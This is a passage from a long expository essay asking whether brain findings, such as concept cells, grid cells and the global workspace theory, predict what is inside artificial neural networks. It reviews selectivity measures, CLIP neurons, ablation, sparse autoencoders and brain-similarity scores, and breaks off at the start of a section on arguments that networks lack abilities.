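The second row is the important control, because picking the best of many units and thresholds inflates the score. The same selection in a network with random weights gained only one or two points, so training produced most of the improvement. When Le and colleagues removed the images with detectable faces from the training data and trained again, the best face score dropped to 72.5%, below that of a simple filter.

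The cat unit was nevertheless a mediocre detector of cats. It misclassified a quarter of the images, whereas answering "no" every time would misclassify 35%. It also responded to a category, so even a perfect score wouldn't have made it the counterpart of a cell that responds to one person. The experiment shows that selectivity for a category can arise from unlabelled data, but not how selective a unit must be to count as a "cat unit".

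### One unit, several verdicts

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, compared the common measures on the same units. They used AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012 that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, and recorded the responses of about 5,200 of its intermediate units to the 721,536 photographs it had classified correctly. One of these units seemed to detect monarch butterflies:

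| Measure | What it asks | Butterfly unit |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Of the 60 images that activate the unit most, what share belongs to one category? | 0.98 |
| Class selectivity index | How far does the average response to the favourite category exceed the average response to everything else? | 0.92 |
| Recall | What share of all the butterflies is among those 60 images? | 0.05 |
| Informedness | At the best threshold, what is the share of butterflies above it minus the share of other images above it? | 0.82 |
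| Localist selectivity | Does every butterfly activate the unit more than every other image does? | No |

The unit picked out only 59 of 1,241 butterflies, and 72 photographs of butterflies didn't activate it at all, even though the first two measures make it look like a butterfly detector.

The class selectivity index can be misleadingly high when there are many categories. It is (*A* − *B*) / (*A* + *B*), where *A* is a unit's average response to the category that activates it most and *B* is its average response to all other categories. Suppose a unit responds with a strength of 10 to one category, 9 to nine others and 0 to the remaining 990. *B* is then only about 0.08, and the index is 0.98, although the unit barely distinguishes the ten categories it responds to from one another.

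No unit in the sample met the localist standard. On a less strict version of that test, the best unit ranked only 8% of its category's images above every image from other categories. Gale and colleagues conclude that networks of this kind do not learn object detectors in their intermediate layers. They add that the result fits the theory that selective units develop in networks that must hold several items at once, since AlexNet processes one image at a time. They concede that the recurrent networks in which researchers had found perfectly selective units were very small, so size might explain the difference.

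Part of their case against the butterfly unit depends on how rare butterflies are in the dataset. They report that over 99% of the images above the unit's best threshold show something else. But butterflies make up less than 0.2% of the images, so even a threshold that let through only 10% of the other images would let through about 72,000 of them. With equal numbers of butterfly images and other images, about 91% of those above the same threshold would show butterflies.

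The invariance score used in the 2005 recordings of concept cells doesn't account for how rare a concept is among the images. The median score for the invariant clusters was 0.94, and by a rough calculation the butterfly unit would score about 0.9. No one has tested the Aniston neuron on 700,000 photographs. A claim that brains have selective cells and image networks don't could therefore come entirely from the use of different measures.

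Researchers also interpret units by generating an image that activates a unit as strongly as possible and looking at it. Gale and colleagues showed people sets of such images and asked whether they had an object in common. At least 80% of viewers said yes for 59% of AlexNet's output units, which training had assigned to categories, but for fewer than 5% of the intermediate units. When viewers agreed on an object for an intermediate unit, that object usually wasn't in the photograph that activated the unit most.

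### People in CLIP

The closest match to human concept cells comes from CLIP, an OpenAI system. It has one network for images and another for text, trained together to match internet pictures with their captions. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) examined the image network in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*. One unit responded to photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him and pictures of the word "spider". The researchers compared it with the human neuron that responded to Halle Berry. They found no unit for Jennifer Aniston, but a unit for the programme *Friends* responded to her.

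The team studied the unit for Donald Trump most closely. They hand-labelled about 650 images that activated it to different degrees. Over 90% of the images that drove it more than 30 standard deviations above zero were related to Trump. It responded more weakly to associates such as Mike Pence, much as the Aniston neuron also responded to Lisa Kudrow. This is good evidence about the unit's strongest responses, but like the precision score for the butterfly unit, it doesn't show how many pictures of Trump the unit misses.

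Not all units were of this kind. In a sample of 50 units from the last convolutional layer, the team could give a single clear interpretation to 76%, plus or minus about 12 percentage points. Another 18% responded to several unrelated things. CLIP represents most of the people it recognises with a combination of units rather than a unit of their own. Which people get a unit varies between CLIP models, and only Trump had one in every model the team examined. In OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons*, the researchers could not find a San Francisco unit, even though CLIP can often tell that a photograph was taken there. They suspected that a direction, or some more complicated pattern, carried the information.

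There is some evidence that CLIP uses such units. A classifier that used only about three units per category placed the right answer among its top five guesses for 56% of ImageNet photographs, which span 1,000 categories. One unit responded to both piggy banks and the string "$$$", and the researchers exploited this by writing dollar signs on a picture of a dog, which made CLIP classify it as a piggy bank. This is weaker evidence than switching off that unit would provide, because writing on a picture changes many units at once.

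CLIP is also relevant to the bridging premise that cells for individual people develop in any system that must recognise a person both from pictures and from a name. An earlier image network, trained without captions, had a unit that responded to photographs of faces in general but not significantly to drawings or text. The contrast with CLIP fits the premise but isn't a controlled test, since the two networks differed in many ways besides captions.

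### Removing selective units

If selective units are especially important to a network's performance, removing them should reduce it more than removing other units. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this in three image-recognition networks. They set one unit at a time to zero, measured how much the network's performance fell, and compared that drop with the unit's class selectivity index.

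In a small network that reads handwritten digits, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was 0.095, close to zero. In an 11-layer network that sorts photographs into ten categories, it was −0.428, so removing the more selective units tended to do less harm. Most of that negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. In a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, removing highly selective units also did no more harm than removing unselective ones.

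They also removed units cumulatively and found that networks that generalised poorly depended more heavily on individual units. Networks that had memorised random labels lost accuracy after fewer removals than networks that had learned real ones. Among 200 networks with the same design and training data, the five that did best on new images withstood removals better than the five that did worst.

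These results count against the idea that the most selective units are the most important ones overall, but they are weaker evidence about a unit for one celebrity. Suppose a network is right 60% of the time on 1,000 equally common categories, and removing a unit wipes out its ability to recognise one of them. Overall accuracy falls by only 0.06 percentage points, which is easy to miss. A search for a Clinton unit therefore has to measure how removing a unit affects answers about Clinton. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, describe work by Zhou and colleagues that measured accuracy on individual categories. Removing selective units did lower accuracy on particular categories, though not always the one the unit preferred, and gains in other categories often hid the loss.

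Redundancy causes another problem, because removing one of two units that carry the same information does nothing, even if removing both would be disastrous. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation*, confirmed the weak result for single units but also removed many units together. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes selectivity as mildly beneficial when many units are removed together.

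### Training networks to have less selectivity

Ablation can show only what happens when a finished network loses a unit that it had during training. It can't show whether the network needed selective units in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos therefore changed the training. They added the average class selectivity index, *S*, to the quantity that training minimises:

loss = classification error − *α* × *S*

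A negative *α* penalises selective units, and a positive one rewards them. The team trained 20 networks from different random starting points at each setting.

In one network, trained on small photographs from 200 categories, setting *α* to −1 cut the average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. Cutting selectivity further, to 0.12, left accuracy close to the original 51.6%. In another network, with ten categories, reducing selectivity by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by roughly two percentage points. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy at every strength tested, and at the strongest setting accuracy in the first network fell to about 25%.

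A network could lower the penalty without losing selectivity by rotating it from single units into directions, which are weighted combinations of units. Leavitt and Morcos checked for this by searching for the direction with the highest class selectivity. The highest selectivity they found also fell as the penalty grew, so the networks hadn't simply moved it into other directions. In the last two convolutional layers, however, it hardly changed. Those layers are next to the output, where the network must separate the categories.

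Selective units are therefore optional for this task. Two networks can have the same design, training images and accuracy, yet differ threefold in how selective their units are. The finding covers only image classifiers and selectivity for the categories in the training labels. Units that respond to edges, textures or individual people could matter more.

*On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that selectivity matters for learning during the first passes through the training data. It also describes follow-up work in which more selective networks withstood deliberately misleading images better, while less selective ones coped better with natural distortions.

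### Sparse autoencoders

He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) note that when units respond to several unrelated things, meaningful features do not line up perfectly with units. A linear probe can still find a direction for a feature, but someone has to choose the feature in advance. A sparse autoencoder searches for many directions at once without a list of concepts.

It is a small second network that researchers train on the recorded activity of the first. Let **x** be the list of activities in one layer, with perhaps a few thousand entries. The encoder turns **x** into a much longer list **f** of feature strengths, none of them negative. The decoder multiplies each strength by that feature's direction and adds up the results to produce a reconstruction **x̂**. Training minimises

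(squared difference between **x** and **x̂**) + *λ* × (sum of the feature strengths)

The first term makes the features account for the activity, and the second, the sparsity penalty, keeps their total strength as low as possible while they do. The directions have a fixed length because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking every strength and lengthening every direction to compensate. Le and colleagues used a similar pair of terms, but applied them to images instead of another network's activity.

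The three concepts that share two units, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), show why the penalty is needed. Suppose only the first concept is present, so the activity is (1, 0). Strengths of 1, 0 and 0 reconstruct it exactly. So do strengths of 3, 2 and 2, because equal amounts of all three directions cancel out. The first set of strengths totals 1 and the second totals 7, so the penalty favors the first, which has a single active feature.

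The penalty also makes the autoencoder underestimate how strongly the concept is present. With *λ* at 0.2, a strength of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.01 + 0.18 = 0.19, while the correct strength of 1 gives 0.20. Some later versions avoid this by fixing the number of active features and dropping the penalty.

Because a low loss alone doesn't make the result a success, researchers also replace the layer's activity with the reconstruction and measure how much worse the language model predicts text. They check whether a feature has one clear meaning, both when it responds weakly and when it responds strongly, and whether changing it alters the model's output as they would expect from that meaning.

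### What the features respond to

In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic applied the method to a very small language model. From a layer of 512 units they extracted more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. The Hebrew feature did not show up in any single unit's strongest responses, so searching unit by unit would have missed it.

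Eight months later, the same group scaled the method up to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of the company's commercial models, in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton and colleagues, 2024). Their largest autoencoder had 34 million features. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in photographs, although the autoencoder was trained only on activity produced by text. When the researchers fixed this feature's activation at ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. Other features responded to San Francisco and to the chemist Rosalind Franklin.

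This is the closest to a direct test of the celebrity argument in a language model. In Claude 3 Sonnet, a direction in the model's activations, rather than a single unit, responded to one famous person. For 82% of the features, even the best-matching unit in the earlier layers had a correlation of 0.3 or less with the feature.

The list of features was also incomplete. The model could name every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them. About 65% of the features in the largest autoencoder never became active. OpenAI found a related shortfall when it trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4. Replacing GPT-4's internal activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction of them made its predictions as poor as those of a model trained with about a tenth of the computing power.

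### Doubts and advances in 2025

Critics then asked whether the features were really parts of the network. Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same activity from the same language model, changing only the random starting point. For one large autoencoder, only about 30% of the features reappeared from one run to the next. If a feature depends on the autoencoder's starting point, it is doubtful that the feature is a basic part of the model.

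Heap and colleagues (2025) ran the control that Le and colleagues had used for the face unit. They trained autoencoders on language models with random weights and got features that an automated scoring system rated about as interpretable as those from trained models. Text contains sparse, recognisable patterns, and some of them remain after the text passes through random weights. A clear interpretation is therefore weak evidence that training created the feature.

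A team at Google DeepMind tested whether autoencoder features were useful for detecting harmful requests from a model's internal activity. The team reported in March 2025 that ordinary linear probes did better than classifiers built from the features, including on unfamiliar kinds of request, and decided to give autoencoders lower priority. A probe may be the better tool for a question about one known concept, such as Clinton.

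Despite these results, the interventions still count as evidence. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used a related method to trace how a model completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found features for Texas between the prompt and the answer "Austin". When they replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". Predicting the result of such a change is a much harder test for an interpretation than looking plausible. The team said its method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts it tried.

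### Networks with sparse weights

Another approach is to train a network whose parts are easier to interpret from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models on computer code and forced nearly all the weights to zero, leaving about one in 1,000 nonzero in the sparsest models. Sparse weights limit how many other units each unit connects to, unlike a sparse code, which limits how many units are active at once. Having so few connections makes it difficult for a network to spread a concept over many units.

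The researchers then searched for the smallest set of parts that could still do a given task, fixing everything else at its average value. These sets were about 16 times smaller in the sparse-weight networks than in comparable ordinary ones. One task was to close quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark. One unit detected quotation marks, another distinguished single from double, and a later component copied that information to the end of the text. Removing these parts made the model fail.

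Single units with clear functions can therefore exist in a language model, at least for simple tasks. But they appeared because the researchers restricted the wiring, and models restricted this way need far more computing power than ordinary ones of similar ability. So the result doesn't show that large commercial models contain units of the same kind.

### Why the brain finding could not settle the question

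Some networks have units much like concept cells, but many concepts are represented by directions in activation space rather than by single units. Whether a concept has its own unit depends on the network's design and training, and partly on chance. The CLIP models were closely related, yet different models had units for different people. Leavitt and Morcos changed how selective the units were by changing one number in the training. If networks this similar can differ, even a very good recording from a patient's hippocampus cannot determine what is inside a language model.

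The recordings could still suggest what to look for, as they did for Le and colleagues. Researchers found CLIP's Spider-Man unit without even that help. According to the contribution notes of Goh and colleagues, two of the researchers came across it while looking through the images that activated each unit most, and a different member of the team drew the connection to the brain.

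## Whether training on the same task makes networks resemble brains

Even if similar training doesn't make two networks match unit by unit, networks and brains might still resemble each other in less detailed ways. The best reason to expect this is the premise that systems that solve the same problem using similar data arrive at similar solutions. If that is true, a discovery about the visual cortex is evidence about image-recognition networks, because both have to recognise objects in ordinary scenes.

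### The convergence premise

In that form the premise is too vague to test. A testable version has several blanks to fill in:

If two systems do task T about equally well and learned it from similar data D under similar constraints C, their internal representations are alike in respect R.

People who rely on the premise often specify only the task, but the constraints include a system's size, its wiring and the energy it can use, and brains and networks usually differ in all of these. The respect R matters just as much. For the celebrity argument, R has to be the selectivity of single units, so it would not be enough for a brain and a network to group pictures of people in the same way.

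The main argument for the premise is the contravariance principle, which Rosa Cao and the neuroscientist Daniel Yamins presented in *Explanatory models in neuroscience, Part 2* (2024). In *Contravariance Theory* (2026), Yamins and Nayebi restate it as the claim that, for a network of a given size, a harder task has fewer solutions, so any two solutions are more likely to be alike.

A task with three on-off inputs and one on-off output has eight possible input combinations, and therefore 2⁸ = 256 possible rules for assigning outputs. If the task fixes the right output for three of the combinations, 32 rules remain, and if it fixes seven, two remain. But two networks that follow the same rule can still compute it by different internal steps, so the argument needs a further assumption to reach a conclusion about the inside of a network.

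Yamins and Nayebi supply one by considering networks with few or no spare units. They distinguish two ways for layers to match. In weak alignment, each unit in one network equals a weighted sum of the other network's units, plus a constant. In strong alignment, the units correspond one to one, apart from scale.

The earlier example of rotating two concepts on two units shows why weak alignment can sometimes imply strong alignment. Suppose one network uses the original values and another uses the rotated ones. Weighted sums convert one set into the other, so the layers are weakly but not strongly aligned. But after both networks replace negative values with zero, only the unrotated network still has different values for A and B together than for B alone, and no weighted sum of the rotated network's values can recover that difference. So if two networks are weakly aligned both before and after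 the nonlinear step, one can't be a rotated copy of the other in this way.

Yamins and Nayebi prove a general version:

share of units that match one to one ≥ *m* / *d*

Here *d* is the number of units in the layer, and *m* is the fewest units that a network of that design can use nonlinearly and still solve the task. For a layer of 1,000 units, the theorem guarantees that at least 80% match if the task requires 800 of them, but only 5% if it requires 50. Another theorem shows that if two networks match linearly at their last layer, and both are minimal solutions to a hard enough task, the match extends to their earlier layers.

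Yamins and Nayebi conclude that convergence between networks and brains is "probably inevitable". The theorems support this only if their assumptions hold for brains. The main results concern two networks with the same kind of layers and the same nonlinear function, and nobody has shown that this describes the cortex. Trained networks also often perform almost as well after researchers remove a unit, which suggests that *m* may be well below *d*. The theorems are more useful for identifying what would have to be true for units to match.

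### Edge detectors, object recognition and converging models

The oldest evidence for convergence comes from V1, the first area of the cortex to process vision. Many V1 neurons respond to an edge at a particular place and angle. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code for natural images*, tested whether a program would learn such detectors without being given them. The program learned a set of patterns and added them up to reconstruct small patches of natural photographs. Like a sparse autoencoder, it was trained to minimize the reconstruction error plus a penalty for using many patterns at once. Neither term refers to edges, but the program learned small, slanted patterns of light and dark much like those that V1 neurons respond to.

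Similar patterns appear in the early layers of AlexNet, which learned to classify photographs instead of reconstructing them. Two different tasks therefore led to the same detectors, which is good evidence that almost any system that learns efficiently from natural images will develop them. It also suggests that the data matter more than the task. It gives no reason to expect a counterpart to these detectors in a language model that has never processed an image.

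In *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex* (2014), Yamins, Hong and colleagues recorded from the inferior temporal cortex, a later stage of vision, while monkeys looked at pictures of objects. They tried to predict each recording from a weighted sum of the activity of a network's units. The network had been trained to categorise objects, without any neural data. Its last layer predicted about half of the explainable variance, which is the variation in a neuron's response that recurs when the same picture appears again. Across many candidate networks, those that categorised objects better also predicted the neurons better.

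The layers also matched the visual areas in order, with early layers best predicting early areas and later layers best predicting later ones. Yamins and Nayebi cite this pattern as evidence that networks don't predict neurons merely because they have so many units to combine. Having many units wouldn't by itself put the layers in order.

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues argued more broadly that the representations in AI models are converging as the models improve, even between models trained on images and models trained on text. To compare two models, they found an item's nearest neighbours in each model's representation and measured the fraction shared, so three shared neighbours out of ten would give an overlap of 0.3. Better vision models overlapped more with one another, and better language models overlapped more with vision models. But the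 highest overlap between vision and language models was only about 0.16, and Huh and colleagues left open whether this was a strong match with noise or a poor match.

Besides giving these models the same tasks, developers train them by similar methods, often with similar designs and on data from the internet. Brains share none of these other features, so agreement among the models is weaker evidence about brains.

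### How similarity scores work

Much of the evidence for convergence depends on scores that compare networks with brain recordings. The best known is Brain-Score, which Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues introduced in 2018 in *Brain-Score: Which Artificial Neural Network for Object Recognition is most Brain-Like?* Its neural part works roughly as follows:

1. Researchers show the same images to an animal and a network, and record the responses of both.
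2. Using most of the images, they fit a weighted sum of the units in one layer to each neuron's responses.
3. They use the weighted sum to predict the neuron's responses to the remaining images, and correlate the predictions with the recordings.
4. They divide the correlation by the noise ceiling, an estimate of the highest correlation possible given that the neuron responds a little differently each time.
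5. They take the median over the neurons in each brain area and average it with the scores for other areas and for behaviour.

Suppose a network's predictions for a neuron correlate with the neuron's responses at 0.48, and the neuron's noise ceiling is 0.80. The score is 0.48/0.80, or 0.60. The share of variance is the square of the correlation, so the network accounts for 36% of the explainable variance.

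A high score could mean that the network and the brain use the same features, or that they use different features that tend to occur together in the test pictures. Suppose a neuron responds to an animal's outline and a network unit responds to its fur. If each feature is present in half of the pictures, and the two are both present or both absent in 90% of them, the neuron and the unit correlate at 0.8. In new pictures where outline and fur vary independently, the correlation drops to zero.

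Another possible cause is the flexibility of the fit, since a weighted sum of thousands of varied units can imitate many response patterns. In several studies, networks with higher-dimensional activity predicted neurons' responses better. Even networks with random weights often score well above chance, as Yamins and Nayebi acknowledge, though usually below trained ones. The score of an untrained network of the same design is therefore a better baseline than zero.

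Scores of this kind also can't show whether a concept has its own unit. Rotating a layer's activity changes what every unit responds to, but the weighted sums can undo the rotation, so a network with a Clinton unit would get the same score as a rotated copy without one. A high Brain-Score is therefore no evidence for the celebrity argument unless the network and the brain also meet the conditions of the alignment theorems.

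Bowers and colleagues (2023), in *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision*, object to relying on such scores at all. They argue that predicting responses to a fixed set of pictures doesn't show why the predictions succeed, and that researchers should instead run experiments that change one factor at a time, as psychologists do. In such experiments, many networks that score well behave unlike people. For example, when researchers gave a picture of a cat the skin texture of an elephant, people still saw a cat, but standard image networks tended to answer "elephant".

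Guest and Martin identified the same gap between correlation and mechanism, and these experiments show that it matters. Golan and colleagues (2023) replied that such failures count against particular networks, not against network models in general, because researchers can change the training and test again. That is a fair defence of the research programme, but it doesn't help someone infer what an existing network does from what the brain does, since that inference failed for real networks in the cat experiment.

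### Whether better networks still predict the brain better

If harder tasks leave fewer solutions, networks should become more brain-like as they improve. Yamins and Nayebi describe this as a key finding in vision, hearing and language. In vision, good networks are clearly more brain-like than weak ones, but among the best networks, better performance no longer goes with greater similarity to the brain. Schrimpf and colleagues already found in 2018 that the relationship weakened above about 70% accuracy on ImageNet.

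Linsley and colleagues (2023) found in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models of inferotemporal visual cortex* that recent gains in accuracy came with poorer predictions of neural activity in that region. Gokce and Schrimpf (2024) trained more than 600 networks under controlled conditions for *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*. With larger networks and more data, the networks' behaviour continued to become more like that of primates, but their match to neurons levelled off.

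Results for language looked more favourable at first. *The neural architecture of language* (Schrimpf and colleagues, 2021) compared 43 language models with brain recordings of people reading or listening. Models that predicted the next word better also predicted brain activity better. *Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI* (Antonello, Vaidya and Huth, 2023) found that larger models kept getting better at predicting brain activity, up to 30 billion parameters, with gains roughly proportional to the logarithm of model size.

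Later work complicates both findings. AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *From Language to Cognition*, followed models through training. The models' match to the brain's language areas grew early, along with their command of grammar, then levelled off while their knowledge and reasoning kept improving. Model size did not reliably predict the match once the team controlled for the number of features available for the fit.

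Feghhi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, found a problem in how some studies had divided their data. Brain recordings made moments apart resemble each other, so when researchers split them at random, many test recordings closely resemble ones used for fitting. On such splits, a simple feature that recorded only closeness in time predicted the test recordings better than the language models did.

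Defenders of convergence could answer that the newest networks no longer do the brain's task. An image network that learns to distinguish 1,000 categories from millions of labelled photographs solves a problem no monkey faces, and a language model reads far more text than any person. The convergence premise requires similar tasks and data, so it doesn't predict a better match in these cases. But the premise then also gives less support to arguments about the newest networks, the networks people most want to draw conclusions about.

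### Grid cells in trained networks

Grid cells are a test of the premise at the level of single units. These neurons are in the entorhinal cortex, next to the hippocampus. As a rat explores a room, each grid cell fires at many places that form a hexagonal pattern across the floor. Researchers have found grid cells in mice, bats and humans too. The cells come in groups called modules, each with its own spacing between the places where its cells fire.

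One explanation is that grid cells help with path integration, which is keeping track of position by adding up one's own movements. Someone who walks three steps north and four steps east in the dark can work out that the starting point is five steps away. Within a module, the same movement always shifts activity from a given cell to the same next cell, wherever the animal is, so one set of connections works across the whole room. Several modules together can distinguish many places. Along a straight line, modules that repeat every 30, 40 and 50 centimetres return to the same combination only after 6 metres.

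Two teams reported that networks trained for navigation developed similar units. Cueva and Wei (2018), in *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, trained networks to work out their location from speed and direction. Some units became grid-like, and others responded to borders or bands of space, as some neurons do. At DeepMind, Banino and colleagues (2018), in *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents*, found grid-like responses in about a quarter of the units in one layer. These results looked like strong support for convergence, because the same unusual pattern had appeared in brains and in networks that solved the same problem.

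In 2022, Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete tested how general the result was by training more than 11,000 networks on path integration, varying the design, the training settings and the form of the output. About 90% learned the task, but only about 10% of those had grid-like activity, even though a network needed just one high-scoring unit to be counted as having it.

Whether grid-like units appeared depended in large part on the form of the output. Many of these networks learn to reproduce the activity of simulated place cells, neurons that each fire at a particular place, rather than to output coordinates. The researchers decide how those cells behave, and grid-like units appeared only when each cell had a single firing area surrounded by a ring of inhibition and all the areas were of similar size, within a narrow range.

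The ring matters because it gives the target pattern a preferred length. Suppose excitation follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 cm and inhibition follows one with a standard deviation of 20 cm, with equal totals. Any such pattern is a sum of waves of different lengths. A plain bell curve is strongest at the longest waves, but the difference between these two has strength

e^(−50*k*²) − e^(−200*k*²)

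where *k* is 2π divided by the wavelength in centimetres. The strength is zero for very long waves and peaks at a wavelength of about 65 cm. A network with limited capacity does best to reproduce the strongest waves first. Three waves of this length, at 60 degrees to one another, add up to a hexagonal grid with peaks about 75 cm apart. If the researcher doubles the widths of the bell curves, the spacing doubles too, although the task of tracking position hasn't changed.

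Sorscher, Mel and colleagues had already developed a theory of this process in *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells* (2019). They linked older models, in which researchers set the connections by hand to produce grids, with networks trained to navigate. A later version, *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, explained why grids become hexagonal when firing rates can't be negative. In it, they also reported that their trained networks fitted neural recordings significantly better than hand-designed models did.

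They therefore rejected the claim that the result was fragile. Their reply, *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*, whose authors included Yamins and Nayebi, interpreted the disputed simulations using this earlier theory. If the theory identifies the conditions under which grids should appear, it is not surprising that networks outside those conditions lack them. *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, 2023) maintained that trained networks almost never develop grid-like tuning unless researchers insert it by means unrelated to path integration.

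The two sides disagree more about whether the extra conditions are justified than about the simulations. Banning negative firing rates is easy to justify because real neurons can't have them. Giving all simulated place cells firing areas of the same size, each surrounded by a ring of inhibition, is harder to justify, since real firing areas vary in size and one cell can have several. Either way, path integration alone doesn't determine whether a network develops grid cells. In the 2022 study, most networks that tracked their position well did not develop them, so predicting grid cells because rats have them would usually have been wrong.

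Training networks on a fuller description of the problem may work better. *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026), a review of these theories, favours those that combine path integration with an efficient, nonlinear code for position. Most models without the nonlinear code produce only one module of grid cells, while animals have several. This fits the idea that stronger constraints leave fewer solutions. But researchers found these constraints partly by looking for ones that reproduce the known cells, so the fit is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

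### A brain theory tested in a language model

A theory of the brain can also suggest what to look for in a network, without assuming that the network has it. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic used global workspace theory this way in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed the theory in 1988, and the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux developed a version based on neurons.

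According to the theory, specialised processes such as recognising faces or keeping one's balance run in parallel without awareness. At any moment, a small amount of information enters a shared workspace, which makes it available to all these processes. A person can then report that information, hold it in mind and reason with it. In the brain version, information enters by ignition, a sudden surge of activity about a quarter of a second after a stimulus. The workspace also has limited capacity, so one item can keep another out.

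Gurnee and colleagues looked for something with the same functions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, starting with the ability to report. For each word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary, they calculated which direction in a layer's activity, if slightly strengthened, would make the model more likely to produce that word, immediately or later. They averaged this effect over 1,000 prompts to separate a general readiness to use a word from the word's role in one particular sentence. They call the method the Jacobian lens, after the table of derivatives it uses. The J-space is their name for the activity that a few of these directions can account for.

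They then tested five functions from the theory, mostly by exchanging one direction for another inside the model.

| Function | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Report | Ask the model to think of something, such as a sport, then swap soccer for rugby | The new item was among the top five answers in 88% of trials |
| Deliberate control | Ask it to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying an unrelated sentence | The directions for "nine" and then "seven" became active |
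| Reasoning | Ask how many legs an animal that spins webs has, then swap spider for ant | On 50 questions of this kind, the expected new answer came first in 70% of trials |
| Reuse | Swap France for China in questions about capitals, languages and continents | Across countries, months, animals and numbers, the right new answer came first in 76 of 192 trials |
| Selectivity | Swap Spanish for French while it reads a Spanish passage | It named the language as French but continued the passage in Spanish |

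The first test was bound to succeed to some extent, because the method picks out directions that influence the model's output, but the others could have failed. The result for reuse is the weakest, and success depended on how strongly the model had represented the original item. Doubling the strength of the swap raised the count to 101.

A further comparison tested whether any representation of the same concept would work as well as these directions. The J-space part of a concept's representation accounted for only 6–7% of its variance. Swapping only that part put the new item in the top five in 59% of the report trials, while swapping only the rest did so in 5%. Removing the most active J-space directions at every position reduced performance on two-step reasoning almost to zero but barely affected multiple-choice questions or judgments about whether a text was positive or negative.

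In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) welcomed the parallels but thought that ignition had not yet been fully demonstrated. They suggested presenting a stimulus at different strengths and looking for a sudden switch. In an analysis added after their first draft, the Anthropic team blended the input vectors for two countries in varying proportions. Activity in the early layers changed smoothly with the blend, but from a little over a third of the way through the model, it switched sharply from one country to the other.

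In another test they suggested, the model read a passage that implied France by mentioning croissants and the Louvre, and then had to name either the implied country or a different one. When the researchers removed the direction for France from the early workspace layers, the model could still name France, but it failed about five times as often as before when told to name a different country. In these layers, the model needed the representation to hold back the obvious answer but not to give it. Dehaene and Naccache compare this role to that of the prefrontal cortex.

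The comparison also fails in other ways. The brain sustains its workspace through recurrent loops. In Claude, information passes through the layers in one direction for each word fragment, and the model can continue a line of thought only by writing text and rereading it. About 25 J-space directions are active at a time, while human working memory is usually estimated to hold three or four items. Many of the 25 overlap in meaning, however, and when the model read lists of unrelated words, only about six were present in the J-space at once.

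Dehaene and Naccache also expect the brain to have dedicated workspace neurons with long axons. In Claude, the workspace consists of directions across ordinary units, which also carry other information. Anyone who inferred from the brain that a language model must have dedicated workspace units would therefore have looked in the wrong place. The theory was useful because Gurnee and colleagues used its claims about function without assuming how the model would implement them.

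Anthropic also published replies by outside researchers in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Patrick Butlin and three colleagues distinguish three things: a set of representations that the model can report and reason with, a unified stream of them, and a full workspace that connects separate modules. They find strong evidence for the set, but are not yet convinced of the stream. The method selects directions with wide influence, so it might group representations that work by different mechanisms. They stress that access to information is conceptually distinct from subjective experience, and they remain highly uncertain whether language models have subjective experience.

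Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies how language models work internally, reports that he replicated the core claims on another model, Qwen 3.6 27B. He is persuaded that models have a working memory for intermediate results, but takes no strong view on the analogy with the brain. His own explanation, which doesn't rely on the analogy, is that a model that reasons in several steps has to store the results somewhere, and a shared format is efficient if many later calculations use them.

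Nanda's explanation gives a reason why the task would produce the feature in any system, which the convergence premise often lacks. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the workspace is a solution that learning systems converge on. But language models learn from text written by people, so they may have picked up the organisation of human thought from that text instead of arriving at it independently. Studying a network that had to reason in several steps, but learned from data that people had not written, would help to distinguish these explanations. Gurnee and colleagues propose another test. If a workspace takes its format from what a system can produce, a language model that also generates images could develop a partly visual one.

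## Arguments that artificial networks lack an ability the brain has

Some arguments from the brain conclude that artificial networks lack an ability, as when Srikanth Ramaswamy claimed that they have no way to reason. The general form is:

1. The brain does X by mechanism M.
2. Artificial networks lack M.
3. Therefore artificial networks cannot do X.

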